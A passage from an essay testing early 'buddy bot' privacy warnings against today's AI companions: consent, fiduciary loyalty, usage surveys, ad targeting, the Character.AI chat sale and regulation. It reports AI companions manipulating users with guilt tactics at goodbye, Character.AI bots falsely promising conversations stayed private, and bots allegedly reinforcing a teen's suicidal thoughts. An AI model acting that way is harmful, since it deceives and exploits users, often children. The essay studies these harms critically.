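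Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, is more favourable to age checks in general. He has called them a potentially valuable way to reduce harm to children, according to Lexpert's *Federal privacy commissioner’s new age assurance guidance aims for safer online experience*. His office has also published guidance on limiting their effect on privacy.

The dilemma is less stark than it was in 2005, because websites can now use face scans to estimate someone's age without learning their name. But the scans are least accurate for people close to the age limit, where accuracy matters most.

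A company could avoid much of the problem by protecting everyone as it would protect a child. Kerr proposed something similar in 2017, arguing that the law should require every new product or service to start with the strictest privacy settings. A website would then have less need to know which users were children. But users could still change the settings, and a bot that had won a girl's trust could ask her to do so.

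### Steeves's later view of consent

By 2005 Steeves and Kerr had concluded that rules on consent and transparency did not protect children. In *It's Time for a Change*, Steeves (2021) argues that these rules suited companies from the start. European governments developed them in the 1970s, she writes, mainly to keep data flowing to bureaucracies and businesses. Canada adopted its version after Europe threatened to cut off data transfers. Canadian policymakers hoped the rules would lead young people to trust new technology and use it, which would provide data for commerce.

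She thinks this failed even by its own standards. In 2000, young Canadians tended to see big companies as trustworthy friends. Later, many called these companies "creepy" and believed they made privacy notices confusing on purpose. In a 2013 survey of more than 5,000 Canadians aged 11 to 17, 83% said the companies running the platforms where they posted should have no access to their data, and 95% said the same of marketers.

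Steeves also rejects the idea that a company may use anything a young person types. She argues that young people protect their privacy by trying to control who sees a message, as well as by deciding what to disclose. A girl who writes to a friend still considers the message private even if it passes through a company's servers. This argument is a direct reply to the opt-in defence, but it is harder to apply to a buddy bot, because the company's program is also the friend she is writing to.

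Steeves would replace the consent model with one based on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which would require policymakers to put children's interests ahead of the market for their data. In 2001, a Canadian government lawyer told a Senate committee that enshrining human rights principles would create "a good deal of uncertainty". That objection has some force, because "best interests" is a much vaguer test than whether a parent consented.

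Young people themselves have not given up on consent. In November 2025, Steeves and Sara Grimes of McGill University held a two-day meeting with 24 people aged nine to 17 from the Ottawa area. Steeves and Grimes report in *Youth Summit on the Best Interests of the Child* (2026) that the participants disagreed about when companies should be able to collect their data, but all agreed that companies must stop using it to manipulate them. They also made control and consent one of their eight priorities. The group was too small to represent Canadian children, but its members distinguished between collecting data and using it against someone, a distinction that consent rules make poorly.

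### Kerr's proposal for a duty of loyalty

Kerr proposed a different approach in 2002, before he wrote about buddy bots. His article *Personal Relationships in the Year 2000: Me and My ISP*, which the law professor Woodrow Hartzog reviews for Jotwell, proposed applying fiduciary law to internet providers. Fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, must act in the interests of those who rely on them. He argued that users depend on a provider to look after their private communications, but the provider can easily do without any one user, so it is tempted to put its own interests first. If a provider invites users to trust and depend on it, the law could require care and loyalty in return.

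A duty of loyalty suits buddy bots well, because ActiveBuddy openly wanted its bots to become users' friends. Under such a duty, a girl's decision to chat would not settle whether the company had treated her properly, and a court would look at what it did with her information. The company could remember her name but could not use her worries about her body to sell her a diet, even if she had agreed to the privacy policy.

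Hartzog notes that Kerr anticipated criticism that the fiduciary idea is too changeable and applies too narrowly. Courts know fairly well what a lawyer owes a client, but they would have to work out what loyalty means for a company with millions of users.

The main objection to a duty of loyalty is that the company's income may depend on disloyalty. Advertisers paid for ActiveBuddy's bots, so a strict duty would probably have ended that business, while a weak one would have changed little. A bot loyal to its users would need funding from someone other than advertisers, and ActiveBuddy's attempt to charge its users did not look promising.

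## How today's AI companions compare with the warnings

In a 2019 tribute to Kerr for Jotwell, three years before ChatGPT, Kate Darling called him "truly visionary" for describing how companies could use virtual agents to manipulate people socially. Her evidence included rumours that bots were influencing elections, and the Amazon teams that worked on the personality of its voice assistant, Alexa, even its taste in beer, which varied by country. Darling knew and admired Kerr, and severe criticism would have been out of place in a memorial. AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants, now allow a harder test of his warnings.

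### How many people treat a chatbot as company

The papers assumed that many people would befriend a bot. In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital released an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

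People can use AI as a companion without considering it a close friend. In most countries, young people were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or low one. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

Young Life's survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries is more relevant to the papers because it covered confiding. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). These self-reports are weaker evidence than the disclosure experiments, but they are consistent with Steeves and Kerr's claim that people will tell a bot things they keep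 from others. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% make significant emotional or social use of AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

The best figures on tweens come from Common Sense Media's nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged nine to 17. Nearly half of those aged nine to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion, as had 36% of nine-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. But only 15% of the tweens who used AI enjoyed it "a lot", according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). When asked which one platform they couldn't live without, 66% of tweens chose YouTube, while 4% of the whole sample chose ChatGPT.

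The survey combined homework helpers with companions, so it cannot show how many tweens treat a bot as a friend. The two uses also overlap. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that most children said they used chatbots both for homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious. A child can confide in a program without being fond of it, although Steeves and Kerr expected affection to come first.

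Emotional talk makes up a small share of people's conversations with general assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. By contrast, ActiveBuddy found that SmarterChild's users mostly just chatted.

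### Bots that keep the conversation going

The best evidence today for social manipulation, the idea Darling praised, comes from how companion apps respond to goodbyes. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined 1,200 real farewells to popular companion apps for their paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). The apps replied to more than a third of them with a tactic that could delay the user, such as appealing to guilt or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments, people who received such replies engaged up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment.

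Nicole responded in much the same way when Kerr tried to leave, but NativeMinds' staff had written its lines. A language model generates its replies, so a reply urging the user to stay may come from the company's instructions, the model's training or the character a user has chosen. The transcripts alone are not enough to tell which, but they do show that the effect Kerr noticed in a single conversation is common in the products now on sale.

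However, the farewells served a different purpose from ActiveBuddy's bots, which promoted products. The farewells kept people in the app, which helps a company that sells subscriptions or advertising space even if its bot never recommends anything.

### What companies do with the chats

Steeves and Kerr had to infer from a few company statements that ActiveBuddy kept what people typed. Companies now disclose this in their policies. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the policies of six American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. All six appeared to use people's chats to train their models by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. The 2005 paper warned that companies would mine conversations to improve their bots, and this is now normal practice among the largest developers, whether or not their bots act as friends.

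Makers of dedicated companions have drawn similar criticism. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots in 2024 and attached a privacy warning to every one. It judged that all but one might share or sell personal data, including for targeted advertising. A company whose policy allows it to sell data may not have done so. The maker of Replika, one of the best-known companions, responded that it had never sold user data or carried advertising, and that it used the data only to improve conversations.

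Meta has come closest to the business model described in the papers. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and adverts they saw on Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and adverts for boots. Users could opt out only by not using the AI. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

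Meta described the change as an extension of how it already used likes and follows. It said people could still adjust their advertising preferences, and that it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects to target adverts. Under those rules, a woman who told the AI that she shrinks Gap T-shirts and adds ribbons could expect adverts for clothes, while her worries about her body might count as health and so be excluded. The change would not affect most of ELLEgirlBuddy's own audience, because Meta has said since 2023 that it uses only age and location to target adverts at teenagers, though a girl who gave a false birthdate would lose that protection.

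In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, starting with American adults on its free and cheapest plans. The company matches adverts to the subject of a conversation and places them, labelled, below the answer. It said that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's replies, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not sell them users' data. It also promised not to show adverts to users it believed were under 18, or near subjects such as mental health and politics. Users can turn off ad personalisation.

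At both Meta and OpenAI, what a person types in a chat helps determine which ads they see, as Steeves and Kerr feared. But as the companies describe their systems, the bot itself doesn't recommend the product. That separation removes much of the trick in ELLEgirlBuddy, where the supposed friend suggested the magazine. It does little about the record of what people type, because the company that holds their conversations can still use them for advertising without sharing them with advertisers.

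### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI's bankruptcy tests the warnings in a situation not anticipated in the papers. Character.AI lets people create and talk to characters with distinct personalities, and it stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). It had 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put itself and its users' conversations up for sale.

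The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). They also said the company had linked each chat to its user's profile and given risk scores to users it had flagged. These records are profiles in the papers' sense, though a company might score risk to protect someone, whereas ActiveBuddy wanted its logs for marketing.

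Character.AI's bots had told users that their conversations were private. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that a character posing as a therapist promised testers from two consumer groups that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". When a user asked another bot about sharing their conversations, it replied, "Not without your explicit permission," according to the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. Yet the privacy policy let the company transfer personal information if the company was sold, Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The company had updated that policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer.

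On this point, the case for the papers is stronger now than in 2005, when Steeves and Kerr had no example of a bot falsely assuring a user that a conversation was confidential. Character.AI's staff probably did not write its bots' promises of confidentiality, since a language model playing a therapist can produce them unprompted. This makes little difference to the user, who hears the promise from a confidant and finds the exception, if at all, in a legal document.

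Character.AI argued in court that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general replied that the company had "promised users they would never sell" their data, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Both descriptions of the policy could be accurate, because companies commonly promise not to sell data and then make an exception for selling the whole business.

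Backers set up the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, in November, a day before Character.AI named it as the opening bidder. The judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind it, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The contract the buyer signed on 16 November called for a court order moving the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's statements in the contract about consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for afterwards, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

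Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind a buyer, but that the buyer could offer users incentives to accept a new one. She wants customers to opt in before their data is transferred. Kerr's preference for consent that continues over time would also support asking them first.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, more than three times its opening offer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that the new owner would run the platform, that the chats were moving so that users could keep them, and that no under-18s' accounts or data would transfer. Many adults would presumably be upset to lose months of conversation with a character. But Rijo (2026) reports in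 *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* that the sale also includes accounts with advertising networks. The exclusion of minors also depends on the company knowing which users are minors.

North Carolina's attorney general announced that the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to advise it on any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The judge will hear the case on 7 and 8 December 2026 and could still restrict the sale.

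### What regulators have done

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has done the most to act on the papers' complaints. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. Under European law a company needs a recognised legal ground, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data. The Garante found that at the time of the 2023 order Luka had not identified its legal grounds for the various ways it used people's data.

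The decision also found Luka's privacy policy inadequate in several respects. Steeves and Kerr made a similar complaint about ActiveBuddy's policy, but the Garante had binding rules to apply and could fine a foreign company for breaking them.

The Garante found that Luka said it excluded minors but had no way to check users' ages, either at registration or later. Luka had since introduced checks, which the authority still considered deficient. The Garante also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. The findings concerned data and who had access to the service, and didn't require proof that Replika had made anyone lonely or dependent. The decision therefore offers the closest official support for the papers' privacy argument.

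The US FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to provide information, according to SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025). The agency mainly asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, and how they warn parents. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they process what users type, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC issues orders to companies providing AI chatbots*. Those last two questions are central to the papers' argument because the answers could show whether a company earns more when people confide in its bot.

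The inquiry is a study and does not by itself accuse anyone of breaking the law. DLA Piper (2025) warned that such studies often take years, and the FTC appears to have published no report from this one by early December 2026. Curi (2026) reported in October that the agency had also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, but that investigation seems to be separate.

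California's SB 243 mostly addresses other harms. Lennett's *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children* quotes the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, saying it aims to require safeguards and let families sue. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. For users they know are minors, operators must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and, at least every three hours, give a reminder to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

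SB 243 sets no general limit on what a companion may record or what its owner may do with the record. ELLEgirlBuddy could have complied by disclosing that it was a program, adding the reminders and referring distressed girls to a helpline, while still logging their chats for marketing. Other states are also working on laws, with nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose, writing for a technology think tank, warns against "moral panic" and argues that bans and age checks could cut children off from useful tools. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

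### Subscriptions, dependence and loneliness

Many companions charge a subscription, as ActiveBuddy briefly tried to do. Subscription income gives a company less reason to run adverts, but the two cases above suggest that it doesn't solve the problem of a bot that serves its sponsor. Luka sold subscriptions and still broke European data rules, and Character.AI sold them before offering its users' chats to a buyer. A subscription changes why a company collects users' confidences, but the stored conversations remain valuable to the company's next owner.

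People who use these companions generally know they are talking to software, as SmarterChild's users did. This weakens any version of the papers' argument that depends on users mistaking a bot for a human. It doesn't weaken the privacy claim, because someone can know that a therapist character is AI and still believe the conversation is private.

Public concern has centred on suicide and other mental health harms, which Steeves and Kerr's paper on tweens does not discuss. Smalley reports that at least seven families have sued Character.AI over such harms, which they attribute to its bots. In one case, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after an intense romantic and sexual relationship with a character. The lawsuit alleged that the company's chatbots had reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks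 Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company settled several of the lawsuits in 2026, so no court will rule on what caused the harm in those cases. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026) notes that in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its bots, a step it called "extraordinary" and more conservative than those of its peers.

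In their 2005 paper, Steeves and Kerr looked for harm in what a company did with a girl's secrets. They did not consider what might happen if the bot responded badly to those secrets. ELLEgirlBuddy's writers could decide in advance how it would reply to a mention of body image, and it was too simple to conduct a romance. A language model can respond to almost anything for hours, so Steeves and Kerr underestimated how much a better imitation of friendship would matter beyond marketing.

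The "Buddy Bots" papers also contain little about what users gain. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and reported in 2024 that 30 credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, so it can't establish how many would have recovered without Replika. Such benefits make the privacy problem harder, because the conversations most likely to help users are often the ones they least want a company to keep.

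Evidence about longer periods is less encouraging. In Gallup's survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers caution that lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI. An experiment can better test whether AI use itself affects loneliness. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02).

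But 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the result is weak evidence about companions. Some said that without it they had asked other people for help. If that explains the result, a chatbot can leave someone lonelier even if it doesn't pose as a friend, by answering questions that would otherwise have started a conversation with another person.
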